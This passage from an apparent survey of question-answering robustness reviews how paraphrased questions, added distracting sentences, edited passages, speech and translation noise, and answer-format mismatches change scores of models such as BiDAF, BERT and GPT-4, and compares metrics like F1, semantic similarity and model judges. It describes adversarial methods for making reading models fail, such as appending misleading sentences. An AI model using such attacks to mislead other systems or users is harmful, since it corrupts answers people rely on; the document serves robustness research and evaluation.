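P(x′ | x) is the probability that the translation system turns x into x′, and P(x | x) is the probability that it returns x unchanged. When a question has many good paraphrases, the probability is split among them, so each one has a low probability. Dividing by P(x | x) makes scores comparable between questions. The cut-off is based on crowdworkers' judgements of sample paraphrases. The filter in step 5 removes the general "What" to "Which" rule because that rule also produces "Which is he doing?"

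Ribeiro and colleagues ran the search on a version of BiDAF. They measured each rule by its flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong when they applied the rule.

| Rule | Example question | Answer before | Answer after | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "?" becomes "??" | How long is the Rhine? | 1,230 km | more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| "What is" becomes "What's" | What is a Hauptlied? | main hymn | Veni redemptor gentium | 2% |
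| "What" becomes "So what" before a verb | What was Ghandi's work called? | Satyagraha | Civil Disobedience | 2% |
| "What" becomes "And what" before a past-tense verb | What did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor | laboratory | 2% |
| "What" becomes "Which" before a noun | What health problem did Tesla have in 1879? | nervous breakdown | relations | 1% |

Flip rates do not translate directly into a fall in score, because they leave out wrong answers that become right and count a shortened answer as a full failure. Adding a second question mark flipped 202 answers, which would lower exact match by 1.9 points on the 10,570 development questions if no wrong answer became right. In another case, contracting "What has" to "What's" shortened the answer "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct", which still has an F1 score of 0.57.

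The rates can also understate how fragile a model is. Nie (2019), in a Stanford reading-group post, points out that a flip rate doesn't account for how many questions a rule applies to. If only 2.2% of questions contain "color", a rule that changes it to "colour" would flip only 2.2% of answers even if it succeeded every time. The double question mark rule applies to nearly every question, so its 3% flip rate is close to the failure rate on the questions it changes. The "Which" rule applies only to questions with "What" before a noun, so the failure rate on those must be higher than its 1% flip rate.

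Ribeiro and colleagues ran user studies on their rules for answering questions about pictures and for judging whether film reviews are positive, but not on their SQuAD rules. For each task, 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing reviewed 20 rules that had passed the automatic filter. On average they accepted 17.3 of the film-review rules as preserving the meaning, but only 8.7 of the picture-question rules. The published SQuAD rules appear to preserve the meaning, but the picture-question result is a reason not to rely on the filter alone.

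Separate raters judged whether individual rewordings kept the original meaning. The program's top-ranked rewording kept the meaning and changed the model's answer for 36% of the picture questions. The share rose to 45% when a person chose from the program's top five.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang put their distracting sentence at the end of the passage. To write it, a program changes key words in a copy of the question, so "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then makes up an answer and combines it with the changed question to form a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, producing up to five versions per question, and removed any that contradicted the true answer. The attack tries every remaining version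 on the model and keeps the one on which the model scores lowest.

Adding a sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4 on 1,000 development questions. A single BiDAF model fell from 75.5 to 34.3. In four of the models that were examined more closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. A manual check of 100 failures found only one in which a reader could take the added sentence as answering the question.

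The attack tests overstability, because it adds a statement with a different meaning and leaves the question unchanged. The 39-point fall therefore doesn't show how much rewording a question lowers scores.

The attack worked less often when the question shared exact phrases with the original passage. The question shared a run of four words with the passage in 41.5% of the cases where an ensemble of BiDAF models resisted the added sentence, and in 21.0% of the cases where the ensemble was fooled. The Doctor Who question is a paraphrase, but it draws the model towards a wrong candidate answer, as a distracting sentence does.

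Distracting text still lowers the scores of much stronger models, at least in longer reasoning tasks. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points when the researchers added four misleading paragraphs. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), reasoning models became less accurate as the irrelevant text grew more similar to the question.

### Retraining on reworded questions

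If question-answering models fail because their training questions were too uniform, more varied questions should help. Gan and Ng used their paraphrasing network to reword SQuAD's training questions, added 25,000 of the rewordings to the training data and retrained all three models. They did this once for each test set. For the neutral set, they took suggested words from the paraphrase database, as they had when building that set. For the adversarial set, they took phrases from passage sentences that contained a rival candidate answer. Nobody checked the new training questions by hand.

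| Reader | Neutral set, F1 before | Neutral set, F1 after | Change on original questions | Adversarial set, F1 before | Adversarial set, F1 after | Change on original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.63 | 88.62 | −0.12 | 63.18 | 73.85 | −0.51 |
| DrQA | 74.25 | 75.00 | −0.52 | 48.94 | 49.86 | −0.93 |
| BiDAF | 73.51 | 75.94 | −0.36 | 38.30 | 47.49 | −1.27 |

The columns for original questions show the change in F1 on the full development set. BERT recovered about a third of its loss on the neutral paraphrases and about 40% of its loss on the adversarial ones. DrQA recovered almost none of its loss on the adversarial set.

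BERT's gains are less certain than its losses. On the adversarial set, its exact matches rose from 32 to 39 out of 56, which chance could explain if more than about a dozen answers in total switched between matching and not matching. On the neutral set, they rose by 11 out of 1,062, which chance could explain if more than about 31 answers switched.

Whether the adversarial retraining raises a model's overall score depends on how often users ask adversarial questions. BERT gained 10.67 points on these questions and lost 0.51 on ordinary ones, so its overall score rises if more than about 1 question in 20 is adversarial. The threshold is about 1 in 8 for BiDAF and about 1 in 2 for DrQA.

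Retraining can also teach a model to resist one attack but few others. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with distracting sentences, and its F1 under the attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the model without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Gan and Ng tested each retrained reader only on the type of paraphrase that its extra training data imitated, so their gains may also be limited to that type.

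Training a model to notice altered meanings can make it worse at handling synonyms. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, trained BERT only on examples with altered meanings, taken from the distracting-sentence data and from SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Its F1 on altered meanings was 77.8, compared with 48.8 for a BERT trained on ordinary SQuAD questions, but its F1 on text the researchers had reworded with synonyms was 26.4, compared with 73.1. Some of that fall may come from leaving ordinary questions out of the training data. Training only on synonym rewordings raised the synonym score to 79.9 and left the score on altered meanings at 48.8.

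In *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022) changed the training procedure instead of adding questions. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers. During training, they picked words at random and replaced each one's numbers with the average for its closest neighbours in meaning. They also penalised the model when the replacement changed its representation of the surrounding text. The smaller version of BERT gained 4.1 F1 points on tests with distracting sentences, 1.0 on the neutral paraphrases and 4.2 on the adversarial ones (from 56.6 to 60.8).

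The last gain amounts to about two questions out of 56, and Xu and colleagues warn that scores on such a small set fluctuate. Model size made a much bigger difference. The larger version of BERT scored 79.6 on the adversarial paraphrases without any defence, 23 points above the smaller one, which fits the finding that larger models rely less on shared words.

### Worst case and average

An average drop estimates how much a model's score falls when a question is put in another ordinary wording, while a worst-case search looks for at least one wording on which the model fails. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each wording of a question correctly, and its errors are independent. Its average score over ten wordings is 95%, but it gets all ten right on only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the questions. With fifty wordings, the same model's worst-case score would be 8%.

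To measure the effect of searching, Jia and Liang ran a second version of their attack that adds one acceptable sentence at random instead of the worst of up to five. The sixteen models averaged 46.6 F1 on this version, 10 points higher than under the full attack. People scored 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 with one random sentence and 79.5 under the full attack. Most of the human drop under the full attack came from ordinary slips, since one slip in up to five attempts was enough to lower the score on a question. A worst-case score for a model is hard to interpret without a human score from the same procedure.

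Searching also makes faulty paraphrases a bigger problem. If 2% of paraphrases change the correct answer, they can lower an average score by at most about 2 points. A search through ten paraphrases per question will include at least one faulty version for about 18% of the questions, and it will tend to pick that version.

*AtomEval* (2026) tested whether rewordings that fool a fact-checking system still make the original claim. Using one attack method, the small model Mistral-7B rewrote false claims and changed a BERT-based checker's verdict 90% of the time, but only 15% of its attempts changed the verdict and also kept the original claim. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using the same method, did both in 52% of its attempts. The raw success rate, which ignores whether the claim was kept, can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order.

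*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports both average and worst-case scores across rewordings. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each user request, and people reviewed and corrected them. The score is the estimated chance, in percent, that a model's reply beats one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, scored 32.2 on the original requests and 29.2 on average over all eleven wordings. Taking its worst wording for each request gave 9.4, and taking its best gave 54.9. Rewording lowered the score by 3 points on average and by about 23 in the worst case. If the replies or the judge's scores vary at random, part of the spread would appear even without rewording, because the lowest of eleven varying scores tends to fall well below their average.

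The worst wording for one model is seldom the worst for another. When Cao and colleagues compared how seven models ranked the eleven wordings, agreement was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of distracting sentences transferred somewhat better between models. The single BiDAF model scored 34.3 on sentences chosen to make it fail, 40.3 on sentences chosen against a different model, and 45.7 on random ones. Questions selected by testing one model will therefore usually make that model look weaker than others.

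The 56 Doctor Who-style questions fall between the two kinds of test. Gan and Ng wrote them from the passages, without a search against any one model, but only for passages that allowed this kind of rewording. Substituting these 56 for the originals in the full development set, with the other 10,514 questions unchanged, would have lowered BERT's F1 by about 0.14 points. Gan and Ng do not report how many of the other questions they could have reworded in the same way.

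## Questions and passages that people varied on their own

Questions and passages also vary when researchers don't reword them, because crowdworkers ask about different sentences, Wikipedia editors rewrite paragraphs, and users mumble, mistype or write in another language. When the meaning and the kind of text stayed the same, SQuAD scores usually fell by a few F1 points at most, about as much as on machine-made paraphrases. Drops of 10 points or more came mainly from unfamiliar kinds of text and from questions garbled before they reached the model.

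### New questions written to the old instructions

Four years after SQuAD appeared, Miller and colleagues repeated its construction using the original team's code, instructions and rules for choosing crowdworkers. They drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using the versions online around June 2016. They then repeated the process with New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods, with passages matched in length to SQuAD's.

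The researchers tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on all four sets. For a human comparison, they practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. The table shows the drop in F1 points from the original SQuAD score, which was 92.7 for the large version of BERT and 95.1 for the researchers.

| New test set | Questions | Average drop, all models | Drop, BERT | Drop, people |
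|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

The Wikipedia set tests for overfitting. For years, research teams had kept whichever version of a system scored higher on the same test, which can inflate scores without making the system better at reading. The old and new scores lie close to a straight line, and each extra point on the original test went with 0.92 points on the new one. Overfitting would have made the newest and strongest models lose the most on fresh questions, and scores on the new set would have levelled off at the top. The score of the top model, XLNet, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, and the researchers' own score fell from 95.1 to 92.4, so the new questions were probably a little harder or less clean for both.

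Exact match fell by 4.6 points on the new Wikipedia set, three times as much as F1, so many of the answers that no longer matched exactly must still have overlapped with a reference answer. The difference was extreme for XLNet on the New York Times set, where exact match fell by about 40 points but F1 by only about 10. The drop remained after the researchers standardised the punctuation characters.

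Because every question in these sets is new, the wording, the fact asked about and the passage all change together. No question has an original to compare it with, so these sets can't be used to measure consistency. The Wikipedia result still makes it unlikely that the models depended on the exact phrasing of the original test questions. But crowdworkers following the same instructions wrote both the original and the new Wikipedia questions, and a user might phrase questions quite differently.

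The larger losses on Reddit and Amazon don't seem to come from how the questions relate to their passages. In a hand-labelled sample of 192 questions from each set, 46.4% of the Amazon questions differed in sentence structure from the text that answers them, compared with 62.5% in SQuAD. Miller and colleagues calculated that the change in the mix of sentence structures alone would account for 1.9 of the 14 points lost on Reddit. The mix of answer types accounted for 2 to 3 points. The passages are a more likely source of the rest, though the researchers did not establish which features of the passages mattered.

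Part of the loss seems to come from training on SQuAD itself. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models on these four sets and eleven other reading datasets. Models given only instructions or a few solved examples lost less than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model given solved examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on average on the other datasets. The scores of GPT models fine-tuned on 1,024 SQuAD examples held up less well on other datasets than those of GPT models fine-tuned on 16.

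### Passages that Wikipedia editors rewrote

Editing a passage, like rewording a question, changes how well the two match. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, searched Wikipedia's revision history for edits to the paragraphs in SQuAD's development set. They took each paragraph's text from just before and just after an edit, and kept the questions whose reference answers all still appeared in the edited text.

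Sixteen fine-tuned models, all BERT or its relatives, did slightly worse on the edited passages. Their F1 scores fell by 0.2% to 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and by 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. These are relative changes, so a 1% loss is 0.9 points for a model that starts at 90. The largest loss on any group of questions was 3.06%, by a version of ALBERT on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0. Ten of the models improved on the unanswerable questions, which suggests that the edits made some of them slightly more likely to decline to answer.

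Language models did about as well. Because these models tend to answer in full sentences, Wu and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained a reference answer. Most of the models they ran on the full set stayed within about 1.3% of their original score. Falcon-7B was the exception, losing 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0.

The same study reports much bigger losses for language models on two smaller sets of difficult edits. GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set of 234 questions, and Falcon-7B lost 28% of its score on the other. But Wu and colleagues built these sets by searching for edits that made the fine-tuned readers fail. They also chose which passage in each pair to call the original based on which order produced more failures. The language models weren't used to select the edits, so their losses show that an edit that makes one kind of model fail often makes others fail too. The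 losses are weak evidence of how much a typical edit lowers scores.

In one difficult passage, an editor had added names to a list of University of Chicago alumni in business. The question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO is on the list. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 model changed their answer from Jon Corzine to Jon Winkelreid, listed as the CEO of another company and a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. The edit misled the models as Jia and Liang's distracting sentences do, though the editor did not intend this.

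To find out which edits cause errors, Wu and colleagues sorted them by purpose, such as copy editing, adding material, updating facts or vandalism. They compared 210 edited passages on which at least one model went wrong with 244 on which all the models stayed right. Both groups had a similar mix of purposes, and the size of an edit was almost unrelated to whether models failed. Some vandalism helped the models.

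The location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where the readers stayed right, but in only 34.5% of cases where one went wrong. Copy editing accounted for more than 40% of the errors because it changed the answer sentence more often than other edits. It is also the edit type closest to paraphrasing, since it improves the wording without adding information.

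When people read the 210 passages that had caused errors, they could still find the right answer in 86% of cases. In the others, the edit may have spoiled the question.

Small average losses may hide a larger effect in heavily rewritten passages. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), the same three researchers tested eight open language models whose training data is public. They scored each edited passage's similarity to the Wikipedia text in a model's training data, with 1 as the most similar, and left out questions that the model could answer without the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, accuracy fell by about 8 points for every 0.1 drop in similarity. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline on samples from four of the datasets. The drop in the models' accuracy fits the small average losses if most edits are minor. But heavily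 edited passages may differ from the rest in other ways, so the trend doesn't prove that unfamiliar wording caused the errors.

### Questions that people spoke, typed or translated

For *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) changed 1,190 SQuAD development questions in three ways and left the passages unchanged. Three people read the questions aloud, and Google's speech recogniser transcribed the recordings. Three people retyped the questions without seeing what they were typing. Professional translators had already translated the same questions into ten languages, and Google's translation service translated these versions back into English. The table gives F1 scores for three fine-tuned readers.

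| Reader | Original | Spoken | Retyped | Translated from German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.66 | 67.13 | 81.84 | 79.98 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 73.61 | 83.37 | 82.13 |
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 57.64 | 68.33 | 66.90 |

Spoken questions lowered scores the most, but little of that loss comes from paraphrase, since the speakers read the questions out as written. One cause is that speech recognisers usually leave out punctuation. Deleting it from the written questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points, and adding a question mark to each transcript recovered 6.5 of the 17.5 points lost. Ravichander and colleagues also examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly from the written version but incorrectly from the transcript. In 14% of them, the transcript matched the original except for punctuation. In 28% the transcript was meaningless, and in 22% the recogniser had dropped or invented a name.

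A better speech recogniser removes most of the drop in score on spoken questions. For *HeySQuAD*, Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues (2023) recorded twelve native English speakers reading SQuAD questions. An older recogniser transcribed a question about the year in which fire razed a building at Notre Dame as "a might yet was the main building in another name raised". RoBERTa-large scored 93.7 F1 on 1,002 written questions and 77.7 on the older recogniser's transcripts. It scored 92.2 when the same recordings were transcribed with OpenAI's Whisper, which got about 5% of the words wrong instead of 27%.

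Transcription still matters when a system has to find its own passages. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) reports that recognition errors caused a gap of up to 18.9 points in exact match on questions that need several searches. Some newer models take in audio without a separate recogniser. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compared spoken and written versions of the same questions, including some from MMLU, and all four models tested scored lower on the spoken ones. On one set of reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni lost about 13 points, mostly on a single type of logic puzzle.

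The typing test isn't really a paraphrase test either, because the typists copied the questions, and only about half of the results differed from the original by even one character. When the researchers had a program add typing errors, errors in every noun and adjective lowered BERT's score by 11.7 points, and errors in every function word lowered it by 6.7. Tang and colleagues had seen signs of the same difference between content words and function words in their Chinese paraphrases. Typing errors still affect language models, but the effect depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), adding errors at a 10% rate barely changed the scores of Alibaba's Qwen models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. At a 70% rate, their score on mathematics problems fell from about 40 to 27.

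Translation comes closest to paraphrase, but many of the machine translations didn't keep the meaning. For example, "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" was translated from Hindi as a question about which earlier market had replaced Grainger's. A native Hindi speaker examined 100 questions that BERT had answered correctly in the original English but wrongly after translation from Hindi. Only 30 were true paraphrases with the same answer, and in another 31 the translation had changed the type of question. Given the sample size, the share of true paraphrases could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, so most of the errors BERT made only after translation came from faulty questions.

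Scores also depended on the source language, and BERT scored only 71.0 on questions translated from Thai. More recent results are better. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which used questions from the international school test PISA, two models scored no lower on machine translations than on human translations.

Language models can also answer a question in one language about a passage in another, without translating either. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) used translations of the same 1,190 SQuAD questions and their passages. GPT-4o's F1 was 83.3 when the question and passage were both in English and averaged 78.8 when their languages differed. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76.0 to 49.0, but the version trained to follow instructions fell only from 77.9 to 72.1.

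In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) asked people to put questions in their own words, which none of these tests does. They took 100 questions from each of six datasets, including SQuAD, and collected two rewrites of each question. They supplied no passages, and the systems decided whether to search Wikipedia. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

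On a dataset whose questions require several facts, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 59.2% on the original questions and 43.4% on the human rewrites. Llama-3.1-8B, which used a different method of deciding when to search, fell from 37.6% to 17.9%. Because so few questions were rewritten, each score on the rewrites is uncertain by roughly 5 to 10 points, but all four combinations of model and method that Jang and colleagues tested this way did worse on them.

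These drops are much larger than those on SQuAD's neutral paraphrases, but they include failures that can't happen when the passage comes with the question. Rewriting a question changed a model's decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases, depending on the dataset. New wording can also make the search return different articles. The drop in the final score combines these effects with any difficulty the model had understanding the reworded question.

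## When the wording of the answer moves the score

Rewording a question can change the form of a correct answer. "How many years did the king reign?" calls for "38", while "How long did the king reign?" calls for "38 years". The crowdworkers who supplied SQuAD's reference answers saw only the original wording, so a system that answers both versions correctly can still lose marks on the second. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem when the system picks a letter. Some researchers instead compare the probabilities that a model gives to the text of each option, so the phrasing of the options affects the score.

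### Correct answers that lose marks

If "38" is the only reference answer and the system returns "38 years", precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/1:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

Exact match is 0. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, discuss a SQuAD question about what, other than many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference answer is "infrequent rain". For the answer "rain", precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/2:

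F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

The correct answer "38 years" gets the same score as the wrong answer "rain" because each differs from its reference by one word and the formula doesn't account for what the word means. Four more of the SQuAD examples show both kinds of error, with correct answers scored too low and wrong answers scored too high.

| Question | Reference answer | Answer given | F1 | Acceptable? |
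|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0.0 | Yes |
| How much will sea levels rise from 1990 to 2100? (shortened) | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0.0 | Yes |
| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.8 | Yes |
| What is the believed relationship between NP and co-NP? (shortened) | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.8 | No |

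To find out how often this happens, Bulian and colleagues collected three fine-tuned models' answers to the SQuAD development questions, set aside the exact matches, and asked people to compare the rest with the reference answers. Raters accepted an answer if it conveyed at least as much as the reference without adding anything misleading or superfluous. Across these answers and another set from the training questions, they accepted 55%. Two raters judging the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

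| Reader | Exact match | F1 | Accepted by people | F1 with one reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.62 | 80.79 | 83.25 | 73.31 |
| XLNet | 88.60 | 94.15 | 96.67 | 86.63 |
| Luke | 89.76 | 94.99 | 96.76 | 87.30 |

F1 was 1.8 to 2.5 points below the human verdict, about the size of the drops on Gan and Ng's neutral paraphrases. This scoring error adds to a drop only if rewording makes more of the correct answers differ in form from the references. If F1 were 2.5 points too low both before and after rewording, the error would cancel out.

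The last column suggests how large that effect could be. F1 falls by about 7.5 points when the script scores the same reader answers against one reference answer per question instead of an average of three. Those references all answer the original question, so fewer of them may match the form of answer that a reworded question calls for.

Adding reference answers reduces the problem. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) took alternative names from databases of people, places and other entities and counted them as correct. Exact-match scores rose on SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but alternative names don't help with a pair like "38" and "38 years".

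Fine-tuned readers copy short spans, but language models often reply in sentences, which makes the mismatch much worse. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The reply "The country is Sweden" gets an F1 of 0.40, or 0.50 with SQuAD's script, which deletes "the". The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations, with three sets of instructions for how to answer. The F1 scores were 18.7, 36.1 and 52.9 out of 100, and the researchers attribute the whole 34-point range to the length of the replies. A reworded question that prompts a model to reply in a full sentence could lower F1 in the same way.

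Kamalloo and Dziri (2023) checked answers to Natural Questions by hand, using a version of the test that supplies no passages (*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*). In more than half of the cases where word matching failed, the answer meant the same as a reference answer.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, proposed scoring answers by closeness of meaning. Their measure, semantic answer similarity (SAS), works in three steps:

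1. Join the system's answer and the reference answer into one text, with a marker between them.
2. Feed the text to a version of RoBERTa that has been trained on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity.
3. Take the model's output, a number that is higher the closer the two meanings are, as the score.

One SQuAD passage says that the Amazon region has "tens of thousands of plants" and, a sentence later, at least 40,000 plant species. The reference answer to a question about the number of species is "40,000". The answer "tens of thousands" gets an F1 of 0, but an SAS score of 0.55 and a human score of 0.50.

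The researchers tested SAS on 942 pairs of SQuAD reference answers, each from two crowdworkers answering the same question. Two of the researchers labelled each pair as dissimilar, roughly similar or equivalent, and a third settled disagreements. On the 566 pairs with no word in common, F1 is always 0, so it can't separate good answers from bad ones. SAS had a correlation of 0.56 with the human labels on these pairs, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The first two labellers' correlation with each other was only 0.61. On the 376 pairs with some shared words, the correlation with the human labels was 0.75 for SAS and 0.60 for F1.

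SAS did less well on answers from question-answering systems. On 3,658 such answers to Natural Questions, its correlation with human judgments was 0.31 where no words matched and 0.54 where some did. F1's correlation was 0.37 where some words matched. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) reports that SAS and similar measures also assess some types of data less well than others. It gives "the NFL" and "National Football League" as another pair with an F1 of 0.

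Another weakness of SAS is that it compares the two answers without the question. "Secondary school" can stand for "secondary school teachers" only because the question asks about teachers. Bulian and colleagues trained a BERT model on their raters' judgments. On XLNet's answers, the model agreed with the raters 89.3% of the time given only the two answers and 90.7% given the question as well. F1, with scores above 0.5 counted as correct, agreed with them 77.3% of the time.

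### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a language model to judge whether an answer is correct. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested this on Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but not on SQuAD. Eight open models answered about 1,000 questions from each dataset. Another language model was given the question, the passage, the reference answer, the model's answer and six worked examples, and labelled the answer "correct" or "incorrect".

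To check the judges, two of the researchers marked answers to 200 of the questions by hand. They discarded 39 questions because the reference answer was wrong, which left 161 questions and 1,288 answers. The table shows each method's correlation with the human marks, averaged over the eight answering models.

| Method | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| F1 | 0.40 |
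| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

In one case the reference answer was "2" and the model wrote "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made". The person and the judge both accepted this answer, but its F1 is 0 because "two" and "2" are different words.

The experiment probably makes F1 look worse than it is on SQuAD. Ho and colleagues told the answering models to reason step by step, but did not tell them to keep the answer short or copy it from the passage. On DROP, Mixtral 8x7B had an exact match of 0.1% and an F1 of 8.8, while the strictest judge accepted about 61% of its answers. On SQuAD, the F1 scores of the three fine-tuned readers that Bulian and colleagues tested were within 2.5 points of the human verdict. Ho and colleagues also converted F1 to a yes-or-no verdict with a cut-off of 0.5, which discards partial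 credit. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raised F1's correlation only to 0.45, so the choice of cut-off explains little of the gap.

Only one person marked each answer, so nobody knows how often two people would have disagreed. The 1,288 answers cover only 161 different questions. The researchers did not test closed models, such as OpenAI's, as answerers or judges.

Judges make mistakes too. On 72 answers about people's occupations, the best judge's correlation with the human marks was only 0.35. When the reference answer was "actor", it accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human marker had rejected. Judges also differ in strictness. Mistral accepted 83.0% of one model's answers on Quoref, while Qwen accepted 70.7% of them, so switching judges between the original and reworded questions could change the score more than the rewording does.

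A judge is no protection against faulty paraphrases either, because it marks answers against the same outdated reference as F1 does.

Papers from 2026 differ in how they grade answers. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of reading long documents, uses a model judge's verdict as the main score and also reports exact match and F1 because anyone can reproduce them. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses a model judge to grade answers to 1,000 SQuAD questions. The *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (2026) rejected a model judge, citing bias and poor calibration. It uses questions with exact, unambiguous answers, and a program checks the replies by fixed rules.

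### Multiple-choice options scored by their text

A multiple-choice test has no free answer to compare with a reference, but the same mismatch can appear when researchers score the text of the options. They give the model the question, add one option after it, and calculate how probable the model finds that option as a continuation. They repeat this for every option and take the most probable one as the model's choice:

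choice = the option i with the highest log P(aᵢ | q)

Here q is the question, aᵢ is the text of option i, and P is the probability the model gives to that text after the question. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt doesn't include the other options. Researchers often divide the result by the option's length, because longer texts are usually less probable.

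*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed a flaw in taking the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Different names for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability, and only one of them is among the options. Suppose the right answer is "computer", and a model gives "PC" a probability of 0.30, "television" 0.25 and "computer" 0.20. If the options include "computer" and "television" but not "PC", the model picks "television", although it gave the right idea twice as much probability.

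*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this can change the result only if the unlisted wordings hold more probability than the gap between the top two options. In the example, they hold at least 0.30 and the gap is 0.05. As the paper's title says, steering a model towards the listed options doesn't always improve accuracy.

Rewording the question also affects this method, because each option's probability depends on the text before it. An option that follows naturally from one version of a question may be an awkward reply to another.

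### Models trained on the same content in different words

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured how large a gap between two models can arise from wording alone. They trained two 1-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on a large English corpus and the other on the same corpus after machine translation into Spanish and back into English. They also trained Spanish models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the Spanish translation and compared them with English models of the same sizes on matching tests in each language.

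Since the content was the same, the researchers treated any gap between paired models as a fault in the measurement. Their remedy, ParaEval, scores each option by its best wording. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes up to five other wordings of every option, right or wrong. A program removes duplicates and any wording that would fit two options. The score of option i is then the highest value among its wordings:

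sᵢ = max over j of log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q)

In this formula, aᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the original text and aᵢ⁽¹⁾, aᵢ⁽²⁾ and so on are the new wordings. The model's choice is the option with the highest sᵢ. Janeiro and colleagues use the maximum to test whether a model recognises the answer in any form. When they averaged over the wordings instead, the gap between the small English and Spanish models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 4.8 points, larger than with the original options.

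The table gives the English model's lead in points. HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text.

| Test | Compared with | Parameters | Lead, original options | Lead, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Back-translated English | 1 billion | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | Back-translated English | 1 billion | 4.4 | −1.3 |
| MMLU | Spanish | 1 billion | 2.7 | 0.5 |
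| MMLU | Spanish | 3 billion | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Spanish | 8 billion | 3.4 | 0.4 |

In one ARC-Easy question, the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a log-probability of −28.9, while the wrong option "Weigh the mineral" had −11.6 (values closer to zero are more probable). Rewording the correct option as "Streak test" raised its log-probability to −10.6, making it the highest-scoring option.

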